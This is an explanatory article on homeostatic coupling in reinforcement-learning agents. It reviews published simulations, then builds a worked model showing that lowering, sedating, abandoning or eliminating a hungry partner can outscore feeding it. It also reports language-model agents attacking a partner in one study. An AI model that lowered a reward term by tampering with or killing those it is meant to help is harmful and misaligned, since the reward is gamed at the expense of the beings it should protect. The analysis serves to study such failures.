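# Helping, altering, sedating or removing a partner under homeostatic coupling

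## Homeostatic coupling and the partner's deviation term

Homeostatic coupling is a way of building an artificial agent so that another agent's bodily need affects it like a need of its own. In a small simulated world, for example, one agent might have access to food while its partner has none. The first agent is uneasy for as long as its partner is hungry. Feeding the partner would end the unease, but so could dulling the partner's hunger while it continues to starve, walking away, or killing it. People who propose coupling intend the agent to feed its partner, but the mathematics describes only how much unease there is and how much of it an action removes.

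### From reward to drive

Researchers train agents of this kind by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes part of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less because the algorithm multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. The agent learns only from the reward, so the reward has to reflect everything the designer wants from the agent.

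In standard reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes this choice as largely arbitrary. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead bases the reward on the state of the agent's body. Homeostasis is the regulation by which an organism keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within the narrow ranges it can live in. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin first proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning in 2011, and worked out its implications for animal behaviour in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

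An internal variable, s, is something inside the agent that it must keep within bounds, such as its energy level. The set point, s*, is the value of that variable that is best for the agent. The drive, D, is a non-negative number that grows as the variable moves away from its set point. For a body with several variables, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance |s* − s| to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root of the sum. When m and n are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Other functions also work, as long as the drive rises in every direction away from the set point.

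Reward is then the fall in drive from one step to the next:

r = β(D_t − D_t+1)

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale. A small example shows what this buys. Let the set point for energy be 0, let the drive be s², and set β to 1. An agent at −0.5 has a drive of 0.25. A piece of food worth 0.1 takes it to −0.4, where the drive is 0.16, so the food earns a reward of 0.09. The same food earns an agent at −0.2 only 0.03, and an agent already at its set point loses 0.01 by eating it. Hunger makes food more valuable and overeating is a punishment, though no designer wrote either rule down. Animals behave in much the same way: Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hungrier rats went on working for food at a higher price.

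What does an agent with this reward end up doing in the long run? Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as the agent discounts the future, the policy that collects the most reward is also the policy that keeps the discounted sum of its drives lowest. For an agent that acts in steps without end, and whose drive stays bounded, the reason fits on one line (leaving out β):

Σ γ^t (D_t − D_t+1) = D_0 − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D_t+1

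The starting drive D_0 is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can raise the left side only by shrinking the sum on the right. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to planning an hour's hill walk to stay as low as possible, with height early in the walk counting most. The walker heads straight for the valley floor and stays there. Without discounting, the rises and falls in drive cancel, so the total depends only on the starting and final drive, and a period of near-starvation in between does not lower the total.

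So a homeostatic agent learns to reduce D early and keep it low. A lasting remedy is worth more to it than one that takes the same effort but wears off, as food does.

### Adding the partner's drive to the agent's own

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, took this framework and asked what would make one agent feed another. Their starting point was an observation about brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. An agent that regulates only its own body has no reason to do this if the food it passes on brings nothing back. So they changed the drive:

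D = D_self + w × D_partner

The factor w is the coupling weight, set at 0.5, and the partner's drive as it enters the agent's own is the deviation term. If the partner is at −0.5, as in the example above, and the agent's own energy is perfect, the agent's drive is 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the agent still has a drive to reduce.

The formula is a slightly odd way to represent "feeling what another feels". The partner's hunger adds to the agent's drive without changing the agent's own energy level, so the agent cannot remove that addition by eating. Because the two drives are added together, the reward for relieving the partner is the same whether the agent is full or very hungry. Within a single body, by contrast, suitable values of m and n in Keramati and Gutkin's drive function make a strong need lower the value of satisfying an unrelated one, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.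 A hungry coupled agent may still feed itself first, but only because eating is more rewarding than feeding its partner.

Coupling differs from merely knowing about the partner's state. Psychologists and roboticists commonly distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to imagine or infer what another feels, from affective empathy, in which the other's emotional state directly affects the observer, who comes to match it. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (2022) describes affective empathy as the more fundamental of the two, present early in life and in rodents and birds. Yoshida and Man's agents have cognitive empathy when they observe the partner's internal state, and affective empathy when the partner's drive is part of their own drive and therefore of their reward.

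An agent can observe its partner's state without being coupled to it, or be coupled without observing it. An agent that only observes can tell a hungry partner from a full one, but has no stake in the difference unless the partner's hunger helps predict its own future. An agent that is only coupled has a stake, but cannot see when the partner needs anything. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, only the coupled agents reliably learned to share. This fits the mathematics, because observation changes what an agent can react to but not which outcomes it prefers. Better perception therefore does not by itself make a coupled agent kinder, since an agent that reads its partner's hunger precisely could use that information to time either a meal or a sedative.

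In both versions so far, the agent receives the partner's true state directly from the simulator. In some experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) had the agent estimate it instead. Each agent displays an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its internal state. The agent with the food learns to decode its own expression into its energy level, then applies the same decoder to its partner, assuming that the two have similar bodies. The deviation term uses the decoded estimate. This is much closer to how animals judge each other's condition, and it makes the agent's concern depend on the partner's expression rather than directly on the partner's state.

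### Why anyone would want machines that can be hurt

The wider programme behind coupling comes largely from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, begin by asking whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. A living thing has at least the goal of staying alive, and on their account feelings are how it mentally experiences the state of its body. A machine that had to keep itself within viable bounds might acquire something equivalent to feelings, and with it a reason to care about what it does. They suggest building such robots from soft, sensor-filled materials, so that the robot can be damaged and can register the damage. Yoshida and Man use "vulnerable" in a related sense, for a body that becomes harder for the agent to look after as its condition worsens.

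Man and Damasio's 2019 paper responds to the familiar fear that a robot bent on its own survival would become a villain. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. If a robot already has genuine feelings, they expect "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" to make it behave ethically and sociably. The magazine's writer thought this might be a bit optimistic.

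Man and Damasio also co-wrote *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a pathway to artificial empathy. Margaret Crable explains the worry behind this work in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California. Developers have mostly taught language models to predict human emotions and produce sympathetic replies. Human sociopaths learn to do that too, and it hardly stops them from harming people. Developers also can't foresee and forbid every bad decision because, as the psychologist Jonas Kaplan told Crable, a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful ones. Damasio's remedy is an AI that plans and acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

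That is very nearly the coupling formula in words, and it is a good argument against indifference, because a system with no stake in anyone's suffering will spare people only when something else makes it do so. But people respond to harm to themselves in different ways. They may see a doctor, take a painkiller, or avoid opening the letter with their test results. Making another's harm one's own carries over all of these responses, and the case for feeling machines depends on the first one prevailing.

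One version of the programme does not use a hand-written coupling term. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that a mortal agent in an unpredictable world does well to keep as many future options open as it can. Where those options depend on others staying alive and capable, the agent benefits from protecting their capacity to act. This is closer to what most people mean by care, since it concerns what the other can do as well as how the other feels. So far it is an argument with an outline of how to test it, and it does not cover partners the agent does not need. Coupling does cover them, because the weight w applies whether or not the partner is useful, but its formula does not include the partner's capacities.

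### What the deviation term depends on

For one internal variable, the deviation term compares the partner's set point with the agent's estimate of the partner's current state. Four things in the world therefore determine the term's value, and a sufficiently capable agent could act on each of them.

- The partner's internal variable. Food raises a hungry partner's energy. In a simulation, overwriting the stored number would do it as well.
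- The partner's set point. If s* moves down to where s already is, the distance between them is zero and the partner has eaten nothing. Set points can move in nature, too: Yoshida and colleagues note that the theory extends to "allostatic" regulation, in which the body adjusts its own targets.
- The signal that reports the variable. An agent that works from expressions, as in the 2025 experiments, responds to the expression. A partner that looks well fed is, for the purposes of the drive, well fed.
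- The partner's being there at all. A distance from a set point presupposes a body that has one. Once the partner is out of range or dead, the formula has no input, and the designer has to stipulate what the term is worth. That stipulation is the absence rule, and if it sets the term to zero, the agent profits from the partner's disappearance.

The agent might also edit its own coupling weight, since with w at zero the partner's hunger drops out of its drive altogether.

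The gap between a signal and the condition it indicates also exists outside simulations. Keramati and Gutkin use it to explain how animals regulate their own bodies. Digestion is slow, so on their account an animal computes the reward of a mouthful from its taste and smell, which serve as an estimate of its effect on the body. This estimate can be too high. Saccharin tastes like energy but contains none, and animals seek it out anyway. The estimate can also be too low. In an experiment that they model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but showed no interest in one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin state that their proof of rational behaviour holds only while the estimate is unbiased. A coupled agent estimates the state of another's body, and it may be able to bias that estimate itself.

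### What would count as helping

Helping here means lowering the deviation term by supplying what the partner needs, while leaving the partner's set points, presence and ability to act intact. An action that lowers the term without meeting the need is a degenerate solution. The definition is narrow and leaves out some kind acts, since changing a set point can be good medical treatment, but it captures what the designers of coupled agents hoped for.

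Now set it beside the formula. If an action takes the partner's drive from D_partner to zero in one step, the partner's share of the reward is

β × w × D_partner

and this holds for every action that ends at zero. The means by which the drive fell is not among the quantities in the expression, so "by supplying what the partner needs" has nothing to attach to. The set point does occur in the drive, but only as one end of a distance, and a distance closes equally well from either end. Presence occurs nowhere. Neither does the ability to act. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional world an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move, so being starved entails being helpless there. The reverse does not hold: a partner that someone ties down and keeps at exactly the right energy level has a drive of zero, and by the formula there is nothing wrong with it.

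When feeding and its substitutes produce the same reward through the partner's term, the choice between them depends on what the agent gives up for each, how long each effect lasts and how much reward the absence rule assigns. A worked model can quantify all three.

Homeostatic agents can also numb their own deficit signals, but animals mostly do not. An animal that numbed its own hunger would starve, and natural selection has had a long time to remove animals inclined to do so. Selection works here because the animal that gets the false relief is also the one harmed by it. Under coupling, an agent that numbs its partner's hunger gets the relief while the partner starves. In the formula, that starvation could affect the agent only through the deviation term, which the agent has just suppressed.

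## What the coupling experiments tested

In the published experiments on coupling, agents could feed a partner or leave it unfed, but they could not numb its hunger. The coupled agents mostly learned to feed their partners. Yoshida and Man presented their simulations at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 and extended them in 2025 for a conference on artificial life. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) then reproduced the effect in a much smaller system, where each decision can be traced to its cause.

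### Learning to feed a partner

The simplest of Yoshida and Man's three worlds reproduces the capuchin and mesh setup. It has two agents, a Possessor that always has food and a Partner that can take no actions. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, a High agent has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's to High. If either agent spends ten steps in a row at Low, the episode ends and the world resets.

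The drive in this world is the negative logarithm of a state's desirability, which is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 at High and 3 at Low, so at a coupling weight of 0.5 a hungry Partner adds about 1.5 to the Possessor's drive. An uncoupled Possessor has no reason to choose PASS, since its own energy may drop during any step it spends on the Partner.

Yoshida and Man trained Possessors under four conditions, 20 times each. In the "none" condition, the Possessor neither sees the Partner's energy nor is coupled to it. In the "cognitive" condition it only sees the Partner's energy, in the "affective" condition it is only coupled to it, and in the "full" condition it is both. Uncoupled Possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy, and their episodes stayed short. Coupled Possessors kept both agents going for much longer,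 in episodes capped at 2,000 steps.

The second world, the grid, is a row of five squares with food at the right-hand end and the Partner stuck at the left, so the Possessor has to carry each meal across. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. Each step uses 0.003 and each meal adds 0.1. The drive is the square of the energy. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so an agent can die of overeating as well as hunger.

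If the Possessor is x below its set point, eating a meal lowers its drive by 0.2x − 0.01. Passing the meal to a Partner that is y below its own set point lowers the Possessor's drive by half of 0.2y − 0.01. With one meal and ignoring the walk, passing lowers the Possessor's drive more than eating does when y is greater than 2x − 0.05, or roughly when the Partner is at least twice as hungry. The Possessor can always go back for another meal, so in practice this mostly determines who eats first. Again, only coupled Possessors learned to share.

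In the third world, both agents move around a two-dimensional field, and either can fetch, eat or pass food. In addition to ordinary hunger, while both agents can move, each has a 1-in-2,000 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7 and leaves it unable to move. Its energy then falls by 0.001 per step, leaving about 300 steps before it reaches −1 and the episode ends. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent collecting a food pellet and carrying it to its immobile partner, which could then move again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to do this.

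### Reading the partner's expression

The decoder in the 2025 experiments estimates the Partner's energy from the Partner's expression, but it is trained on the Possessor. Training reduces the squared error between the energy decoded from the Possessor's expression and the Possessor's actual energy.

In the grid, Yoshida and Man compared trained decoders with decoders that kept their random starting values. In the cognitive and full conditions, they also varied whether the Possessor observed the Partner's raw expression or the decoded energy. The table gives average episode length in steps over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

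| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats falls below −1 after about 333 steps. The cognitive Possessors' episodes therefore lasted about as long as they would have if the Partner had never eaten. Coupling made episodes six to eight times longer when the decoder worked. It is less certain whether seeing the Partner's state improves survival beyond the effect of coupling, because the intervals for the affective and full conditions overlap.

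In the right-hand column, coupled Possessors with an untrained decoder could not accurately tell how hungry the Partner was, yet they kept it alive longer than uncoupled Possessors did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this, and suggest that it may be related to energy being a continuous number in the grid. One plausible reading is that even a random decoder outputs a number that changes with the Partner's energy. The Partner would then have benefited because passing food was the only way the Possessor could lower that number, even though the number did not measure hunger.

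### A rescue without learning

Sanyal's agent does not learn at all. It runs on a hand-written controller that simulates short sequences of actions, predicts how each would leave the agent's own internal state, and picks the one with the best score. The score combines valence and arousal (roughly, how good and how agitated the state is) with two other internal quantities, and it has no term for the partner's welfare. The partner comes in one stage earlier, through the agent's distress:

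d = max(0, s* − E_self) + λ × max(0, s* − E_partner)

Here E is the agent's estimate of energy and λ is the coupling weight. The controller subtracts part of d from the agent's prediction of its own energy, so a hungry partner lowers that prediction. In Yoshida and Man's version, the partner's hunger only adds to the drive.

The first of Sanyal's two tests lasts a single step. The agent has one item of food and an energy of 0.55, and a passive partner has an energy of 0.20. The agent can eat the food, pass it or do nothing. The problem is simple enough to solve exactly. The preferred action switches from eating to passing at a coupling strength λ of about 0.91. Without coupling, the agent eats and ends at 0.79, while the partner ends at 0.19. Above the threshold, the agent passes the food and they end at 0.54 and 0.44.

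The agent gives food to a much hungrier partner only when the partner's distress counts for nearly as much as its own, probably largely because of the shape of the distress function. Sanyal's distress function is linear in the shortfall, so a meal that leaves the partner below its set point brings the same relief however hungry the partner is. With a squared drive, like the one in Yoshida and Man's grid, the same meal brings more relief to a partner in greater need.

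The second test uses a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right and a hazard in between. The agent starts in the middle and has 18 steps. Without coupling, it fetches the food, eats it and then idles, ending with an energy of 0.745 while the partner's falls to 0.02. With coupling, it carries the food to the partner and hands it over at step 9. The partner then ends at 0.27 and the agent at 0.605, which is 0.14 lower than without coupling.

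To check that the coupling caused the helping, Sanyal disabled it and left the planner and the actions unchanged. The agent stopped helping in both tests. It also stopped when Sanyal kept the coupling but gave it the wrong value for the partner's energy, so the coupling does not produce help with just any value. This conflicts slightly with Yoshida and Man's results, in which random decoders did produce some help. However, their agents had a million training steps to learn what changed the decoder's output, while Sanyal's planner has to work with whatever value it receives.

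Sanyal's results are weaker evidence than Yoshida and Man's about the difference between coupling and mere observation. When λ is zero, as Sanyal points out, the partner's state cannot affect the controller's choice, so the agent that only observed was bound to ignore its partner. Each condition also amounts to a single result, because the system is deterministic and all 64 runs of each condition came out identical.

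Sanyal tried coupling weights from 0 to 1 under low, medium and high metabolic load, which changes how much energy the agent uses to live and move, and the value of food. Under low load, the agent helped at every weight tested from 0.25 upwards. Under medium and high load, it never helped at any weight, apparently because no rescue was feasible within the time it could plan for. The partner's distress still added to the agent's own, and the agent had no way to reduce it. An agent in that position has the most to gain from a substitute for help, such as sedating the partner, but Sanyal's agent had no substitute available.

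### What the agents were able to do

| World | Actions | What ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Food sharing | EAT, PASS | Either agent spends ten steps in a row at Low |
| Grid | LEFT, RIGHT, GET, EAT, PASS | Either agent's energy leaves the range −1 to 1 |
| Two-dimensional field | UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT, GET, EAT, PASS | Either agent's energy falls below −1 |
| Sanyal's one-step test | EAT, PASS, STAY | The single step is over |
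| Sanyal's corridor | LEFT, RIGHT, GET, EAT, PASS, STAY | 18 steps have gone by |

In all five worlds, an agent can change its partner's energy only with PASS, which hands over food. Set points are constant, so no action affects them. Expressions come from a fixed network, so an agent cannot make a starving partner look well fed. It might in principle learn to misread the partner instead, but reward does not train the decoder, which learns from its errors about the agent's own energy.

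Agents in the grid, the field and the corridor can walk away from a hungry partner, but this brings them no relief. Neither Yoshida and Man's drive nor Sanyal's distress has a distance term, so the partner's hunger counts equally however far away the partner is.

No agent in any of these worlds can attack another. Partners do die, and in the grid a Possessor could kill its Partner by overfeeding it until its energy passed 1. But when a grid Partner starves or overeats, its drive reaches 1 before it dies. With a coupling weight of 0.5, this adds 0.5 to the Possessor's drive, and the Possessor loses reward throughout the rise. An attack that removed a mildly hungry partner in one step would not cause this rise.

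### After a partner's death

Yoshida and Man end the episode as soon as either agent fails, so a surviving agent never spends a step without its partner and the designers don't have to choose an absence rule. Ending the episode carries no separate penalty, because the reward counts only changes in drive and stops accumulating when the episode ends.

Sanyal instead let the agent's episode continue after the partner's death, so that the ending could not act as a hidden incentive to help. Under the equation for d, a partner with zero energy contributes λ × s*, the largest amount possible, at every remaining step. Nothing in the published equations distinguishes a dead partner from a living one with no energy. In effect, this is an absence rule that counts a dead partner as being in the worst possible distress, so an agent would get no relief from killing. Sanyal's corridor results do not test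 this rule, because the neglected partner's energy was still at 0.02 when time ran out.

### Feeding without looking

The affective Possessors did not quite match their help to the Partner's needs. In the food-sharing world, they passed food so often that the Partner got more than it needed, whereas Possessors in the full condition were more likely to pass it when the Partner's energy was Low. In the grid, Yoshida and Man found that affective Possessors fed the Partner at many different energy levels, and the Partner's drive varied widely as a result.

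The affective Possessor has learned that passing food keeps its own drive down on average, and it passes food whether or not the Partner is hungry at that moment. This is the closest the experiments come to an agent that acts to lower the deviation term rather than to help the partner. The case is mild because the agent cannot see the Partner's energy, and food is at least the right kind of thing to give. The agent is not exploiting a loophole either, because in the grid a meal that pushes the Partner further above its set point raises the deviation term. Yoshida and Man found the problem by looking at when the Partner ate, since the episode lengths alone would not have revealed it.

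### Simulations with a harmful alternative

No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to let a coupled agent choose a degenerate solution, though the work is scattered enough that one could have gone unnoticed. Two simulations include a suitable action but not the coupling.

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated groups of six artificial animals whose energy set point, normally 0.7, falls as a stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol rises. Stressed animals sometimes attack lower-ranking ones, which raises the victim's stress signal. In Khan's equations, the set point drops by about twice the rise in the signal, to a minimum of 0.5. If an attack raises the signal by 0.05 in an animal with an energy of 0.5, its set point falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and its shortfall halves, though it has eaten nothing. The attacker gains nothing from that smaller shortfall because its own needs are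 for energy and company, but an added coupling term would reward it for the reduction.

The other simulation, from Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), lets agents kill. It places two language-model agents side by side with little energy and no food. Each can share its energy or attack, which kills the other agent and takes its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each figure, so the rates are imprecise. To test whether agents kill to end distress, the design would need a coupling term, and killing would have to yield no energy. Otherwise, an agent might kill for the energy instead.

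Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's finding as the work most directly relevant to their own account of care. They also expect that an agent coupled to the distress of others will have an intrinsic motive to alleviate it. The experiments support that expectation, since coupled agents gave up food and time to feed a partner that uncoupled agents left to starve. This shows that coupled agents help a partner rather than neglect it, but none of the experiments tested whether they would also choose helping over sedating, altering, leaving or killing the partner.

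## A worked model in which helping competes with its substitutes

The coupling formula is simple enough that we can calculate how an agent would choose between helping its partner and the substitutes for help. The calculation needs invented numbers for the partner's need and the burden of each option, and a way to combine all of an option's consequences into one score.

### Scoring an option by the drive it leaves behind

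The agent's total discounted reward is such a score. Dividing it by β and writing out the terms gives

(D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + γ²(D_2 − D_3) + …

D_0 occurs once. Every later drive occurs twice: with a minus sign when the agent arrives at it, and with a plus sign and one more factor of γ when the agent moves on. Collecting the pairs leaves

total reward / β = D_0 − (1 − γ) × Σ γ^(t−1) D_t

where the sum starts at t = 1. The weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) add up to one, so the quantity subtracted from D_0 is an average of the future drives in which near ones count most. If the drive stays at a constant level D from the first step on, the score is simply D_0 − D, whatever γ is. A drive that lasts for the first step only counts for just 1 − γ of its size.

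Keramati and Gutkin's proof uses the same identity but covers only paths that end exactly at the set point, which helping in the model below never quite reaches. The identity also holds for infinite paths if the drive is bounded. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, proved a continuous-time version in which −ln γ replaces 1 − γ (0.105 instead of 0.1 when γ is 0.9). Outside biology, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a general method for optimizing the whole distribution of an agent's returns, and uses it to convert such problems into ordinary reinforcement learning.

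Both proofs about homeostasis assume a fixed set point. Under that assumption, a low drive means the body is in good condition. If the agent can move the set point, maximizing reward still means minimizing discounted drive, because the algebra uses only the sequence of drives, but a low drive no longer implies a healthy body.

### Six ways to deal with a hungry partner

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The partner's set point is 10 and its energy is 4, so its squared deviation is 36. The coupling weight is 0.5 and the agent is at its own set point, so the agent's starting drive is 18. The discount factor is 0.9. Left alone, the partner's energy stays at 4 indefinitely. If the agent feeds it regularly, its energy stays at 9, and if the feeding stops, it drops back to 4.

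Effort is in units of the agent's own drive. An effort of 1 puts the agent's energy one unit away from its set point.

| Option | Agent's own drive | Deviation term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the partner | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Help, holding the partner at 9 | 1 at every step | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Move the partner's set point to 4 | 1 at the first step only | 0 | 17.9 |
| Sedate the partner | 0.25 at every step | 0 | 17.75 |
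| Leave, if coupling stops out of range | 1 at the first step only | 0 | 17.9 |
| Eliminate the partner, if the term then drops to zero | 1 at the first step only | 0 | 17.9 |

Helping scores far higher than ignoring the partner but lower than every other option. The last two scores depend on the conditions in the table. For example, if the coupling still applied at a distance, leaving would score −0.1, because the walk would lower the agent's score and bring no benefit.

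It is worth following the rewards step by step. An agent that moves the set point goes from a drive of 18 to a drive of 1, which earns 17. At the next step it recovers from the effort and its drive falls from 1 to 0. That earns another 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, for a total of 17.9. Drive reduction refunds a temporary cost when the agent recovers, minus a little for the wait. (The model assumes that recovery takes no further effort.)

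The helping agent, by contrast, gets its whole reward at once. Its drive falls from 18 to 1.5, which earns 16.5, and each further meal earns nothing because it only keeps the drive where it is. The agent keeps feeding the partner because stopping would send the drive back up to 18. But at any later step it could instead move the set point and stop feeding. From a drive of 1.5, that would earn 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, the same as the difference between the two options at the start, so a long record of helping doesn't reduce the incentive to switch.

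### Upkeep and residue

The 1.4 is the difference between 1.5 per step for helping and 0.1 for moving the set point. Helping takes 1 per step in effort, and the partner's remaining shortfall of one unit adds 0.5 per step through the coupling. Helping therefore requires continued effort and leaves some need unmet, while the substitutes require little or no upkeep and leave no shortfall in the drive.

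Upkeep is needed because bodies run down. Laurencon and colleagues criticize the original theory because its internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent need only reach its set point once. A partner with such a body would need six units of food, delivered once. If that delivery carried a one-off penalty of 1 for the agent, helping would score 17.9, the same as moving the set point. Laurencon and colleagues instead gave their agent a body that drifts when it does nothing, so it has to keep eating and resting, as real animals do. If the partner's body drifts too, the agent has to keep helping, and helping scores lower than the substitutes.

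How far helping falls behind its substitutes depends on how much effort it takes. In Yoshida and Man's grid, a meal lasts the Partner about 33 steps, and fetching and delivering one takes the Possessor ten steps, including the walk back. Walking uses no more energy than standing still, so what the Possessor gives up is almost entirely time. Well-timed meals could keep the Partner within 0.05 of its set point, for an average deviation term of about 0.0004, compared with 0.125 for a Partner at −0.5. A substitute could hardly improve on feeding in that world, and a learning algorithm might well fail to find so small an advantage. The upkeep of 1 in the worked model is an assumption, and the options would be much closer together in a world where food is easy to get and walks are short.

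### Stronger coupling

A designer whose agent neglects its partner would naturally think of raising the coupling weight. With w left open, the starting drive is 36w, and the scores are

helping: 36w − (w + 1) = 35w − 1

moving the set point: 36w − 0.1

The difference between them is w + 0.9.

| w | Ignoring | Helping | Moving the set point | Lead over helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
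| 0.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 34 | 35.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 69 | 71.9 | 2.9 |

Raising w cures neglect. Helping beats ignoring once w is above 1/35, or about 0.03, and its advantage then grows quickly. But moving the set point beats ignoring once w is above 1/360, or about 0.003. Between those two weights, the coupling is strong enough to make the agent tamper with its partner but too weak to make it feed the partner. Above both weights, each increase in w also widens the lead that moving the set point has over helping, because the agent feels more strongly the one unit of hunger that helping leaves behind. The lead shrinks as a share of the total score, so an agent that learns from noisy experience might find it harder to detect, but an agent that reliably picks the highest score will still choose moving the set point over helping.

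A more strongly coupled agent would help better, but that only slows the widening of the substitute's lead. Suppose the agent can choose among any number of feeding plans, each with its own upkeep and residue. Raising w increases the total loss under every plan that leaves a residue, so the smallest of these losses rises too. For instance, if keeping the partner g units short requires upkeep of 1/g per step, the best plan at w = 0.5 is the one in the table. At w = 2 the agent would keep the partner only 0.63 units short, and the substitute's lead would be 2.3 instead of 2.9.

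The widening depends on adding the partner's drive to the agent's own. Laurencon and colleagues suggest modelling empathy in a colony through a weighted average of its members' internal states. In a two-agent version that averages drives instead of states, the agent's drive would be (1 − w) × D_self + w × D_partner. As w rises, the agent's own effort counts for less and the partner's residual hunger counts for more. With the numbers above, these two changes nearly cancel, so the substitute's lead over helping is 0.9 + 0.1w and the order of the options stays the same. Even at w = 1, where the agent gives its own drive no weight, the substitute leads by 1 because helping leaves the partner with one unit of hunger.

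Sanyal's sweep of coupling weights is the closest thing to experimental evidence here, though it included no substitutes for helping. Once the weight was high enough to produce help, raising it further did not steadily improve a measure based on the worse-off agent's energy. At a weight of 1, the largest tested, the burden on the helper rose sharply. These results are reasons to be careful with strong coupling even when food is the only thing an agent can give.

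### What would put helping first

The obvious remedy is to leave the substitutes out of the action list, as the experiments did. Penalizing them also works, but the penalty may have to be large. At w = 0.5, helping beats moving the set point only if moving it carries a one-off penalty greater than 1.5/(1 − γ).

| γ | One-off cost above which helping wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 15 |
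| 0.99 | 150 |

With a squared drive, a penalty of 15 is equivalent to spending one step almost four units from the set point. Yoshida and Man trained their agents with a γ of 0.99, at which a one-step penalty counts for a hundredth of a permanent one. A high γ is normally desirable in a homeostatic agent because it makes the agent look after its body in the long run. Here it also makes the large penalty for a single intervention seem small compared with the penalty for years of feeding.

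A short horizon therefore favours helping when the substitute has a high setup cost. An alteration that costs 5 is better than helping at γ = 0.9 and worse at γ = 0.5. At the model's cost of 1, however, a short horizon is not enough to make helping the better choice, because alteration's lead over helping is w + γ, which is positive even for an agent that considers only the next step. Sedation has a cost at every step, so its comparison with helping does not depend on the discount factor. It is worse than helping when it costs more than 1.5 per step.

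Helping can also win if its penalty is low enough. A permanent cure with a one-off penalty of 0.5 would score 17.95, ahead of every substitute in the model. Ongoing care would also win if effort and residue together came to less than 0.1 per step. Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field contains something close to a low-penalty cure, since an injured agent can fetch its own food again after one meal. In all these cases, helping wins because of its lower penalty, and the agent is indifferent between a cure and an alteration with the same one-off penalty.

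### A partner that keeps declining

Apart from its assumptions about effort, the model's most generous assumption is that an unfed partner's energy stays at 4. This makes altering the set point look simple, because one change closes the gap for good. Suppose instead that an unfed partner loses one unit of energy per step until it reaches 0, then stays there without dying, so no absence rule applies. Feeding still holds it at 9 with the same effort.

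In this version, helping scores highest under the plain formula, at 16.5. Ignoring the partner scores about −27 because its distress keeps growing. Moving the set point to 4 and leaving it there scores 11.5 because the partner soon falls below the new set point.

The preference lasts only until the agent finds a better alteration. Moving the set point straight to 0, where the partner's energy will end up, scores 17.2 if the penalty for the larger change is no greater than for the smaller one. Lowering it in stages scores 17.7. The agent first lowers the set point to the partner's current energy, then lowers it again with each further loss of energy, incurring a penalty of 1 each time. After four steps there is nothing left to adjust, and the partner's energy, set point and drive are all 0.

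## Changing the partner's set points

An agent can relieve a hungry partner's drive by lowering the partner's set point. In the worked model, this scored 17.9, while feeding the partner scored 16.5. Real bodies and people change their set points, so a designer who wants to rule this out has to decide which set point the formula should use after a change.

### Set points that move in nature

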